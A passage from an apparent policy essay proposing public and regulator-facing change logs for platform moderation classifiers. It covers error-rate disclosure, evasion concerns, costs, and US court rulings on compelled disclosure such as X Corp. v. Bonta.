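Each error rate needs a margin of error and a note on how the platform drew the sample. The log should also include updates by outside suppliers and changes in how people label the samples. When Meta's measured prevalence of graphic content jumped in 2025, a dated entry with old and new labels for the same posts would have shown how much of the rise was real. The platform could record whether it thought a new assessment was necessary, so that a regulator could question the decision.

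With such a log, an outsider could work out why removals fell to 3,100 in the earlier example. If the platform had logged a higher threshold that week and a drop in recall from 80% to 60%, fewer drug sellers would be an unlikely explanation. If it had logged nothing, either the users had changed or the log was incomplete. An auditor could check the log against the platform's record of model versions.

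### Secrecy, evasion and cost

Platforms treat ranking weights, thresholds and experiments as trade secrets. A change log can leave these out because it records the results of a change rather than how it was made, and the DSA already requires platforms to publish error rates. Still, some entries could help a competitor, for instance by revealing that a platform had switched to a cheaper supplier.

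A more serious objection is that a public log would help people evade moderation. Scammers could move to Slovak if an entry showed that recall had dropped there, and drug sellers could replace the new emoji once an entry described it. Bekavac and Mayer accept that full disclosure of moderation rules or thresholds would help coordinated groups evade them, and add that outsiders can't judge whether a particular omission is justified. Determined offenders can already learn a good deal by posting variants and seeing which ones survive, but a public log would save them the time and accounts this takes.

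Regulators could therefore receive more detail than the public, and receive it sooner:

| | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Within days | After about three months, or once the platform has fixed the weakness |
| Component | Exact version, threshold and supplier | Type of component |
| Reason | Full explanation | General purpose, without code words |
| Error rates | Exact, by language and type of violation | By language, in broader categories |
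| Rollback | Full record | Date, number of affected decisions and number reversed |

Under Article 40 of the DSA, regulators can already require very large platforms to explain the design and logic of their algorithmic systems. A log would give them that information routinely instead of only when they knew what to ask. But the public would have to trust regulators to read the log and act on it, and an ignored warning would stay hidden for months. The delay would also give a platform time to rewrite an embarrassing entry. To prevent this, the platform could immediately publish a cryptographic hash of each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Anyone who later received the full entry could check it against the hash. The public version would need its own hash. Trujillo and colleagues also suggest hashing transparency reports.

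The work needed to keep a log depends on what each entry has to contain. A platform that retrains 30 classifiers every four weeks would log about 390 updates a year. If each entry took 15 minutes to write, that would take roughly 100 hours. Measuring recall again for every update in 24 languages would take far more work, since even the efficient sampling method described earlier needed about 27,000 labels per language. For routine updates, the platform could instead log the results from its fixed set of labelled posts. Smaller platforms could log only new rules, new suppliers and large changes in error rates.

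### Compelled disclosure in the United States

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak or to silence them. Courts give states the most latitude when a law requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services, as long as the requirement isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Platforms argue that moderation reports are different because deciding what counts as hate speech or disinformation means taking a position on a contested subject.

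X made this argument against AB 587, a 2022 California law. The law required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. They had to disclose whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and provide statistics on enforcement. X sued in September 2023. TikTok filed its reports but reserved the right to challenge the requirements, citing X's case.

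In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that these reporting duties probably violated the First Amendment. It held that they compelled companies to reveal their opinions on controversial subjects, which went beyond ordinary commercial disclosure, and that the state could have chosen a narrower law. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed parts, but the duty to publish terms of service remained. X sued over a similar New York law in June 2025.

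Other rulings affect the remaining tools of oversight. Florida and Texas passed laws that required platforms to explain individual removals, much as the DSA does. Two appeals courts disagreed about these laws, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent both cases back and told the lower courts to consider whether the explanations would unduly burden the platforms' own expression. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit also upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online services assess, before launch, the risk that they would expose children to harmful content. The court held that the First Amendment applied even though the assessments would have been confidential. Giving the details only to a regulator would therefore answer the objection about evasion but leave the constitutional objection unresolved.

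A change log has a better chance than AB 587 of surviving a legal challenge if it stays close to facts. A platform can report the date of an update, the component changed and the number of removals reversed without giving an opinion about hate speech. An error rate is harder to classify. A state could argue that it measures performance against the platform's own rule, like a failure rate for any other product. A platform could reply that counting "mistakes" in enforcing a rule on disinformation means judging which posts were disinformation. The field for reasons is the most vulnerable because it would require a company to explain an editorial choice, and a US version of the log might have to omit it or make it voluntary.

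These rulings don't limit what the EU can require of services it regulates. A global platform that uses the same model everywhere would have to log any update to that model for European regulators, and American users could also read the public version of the log.
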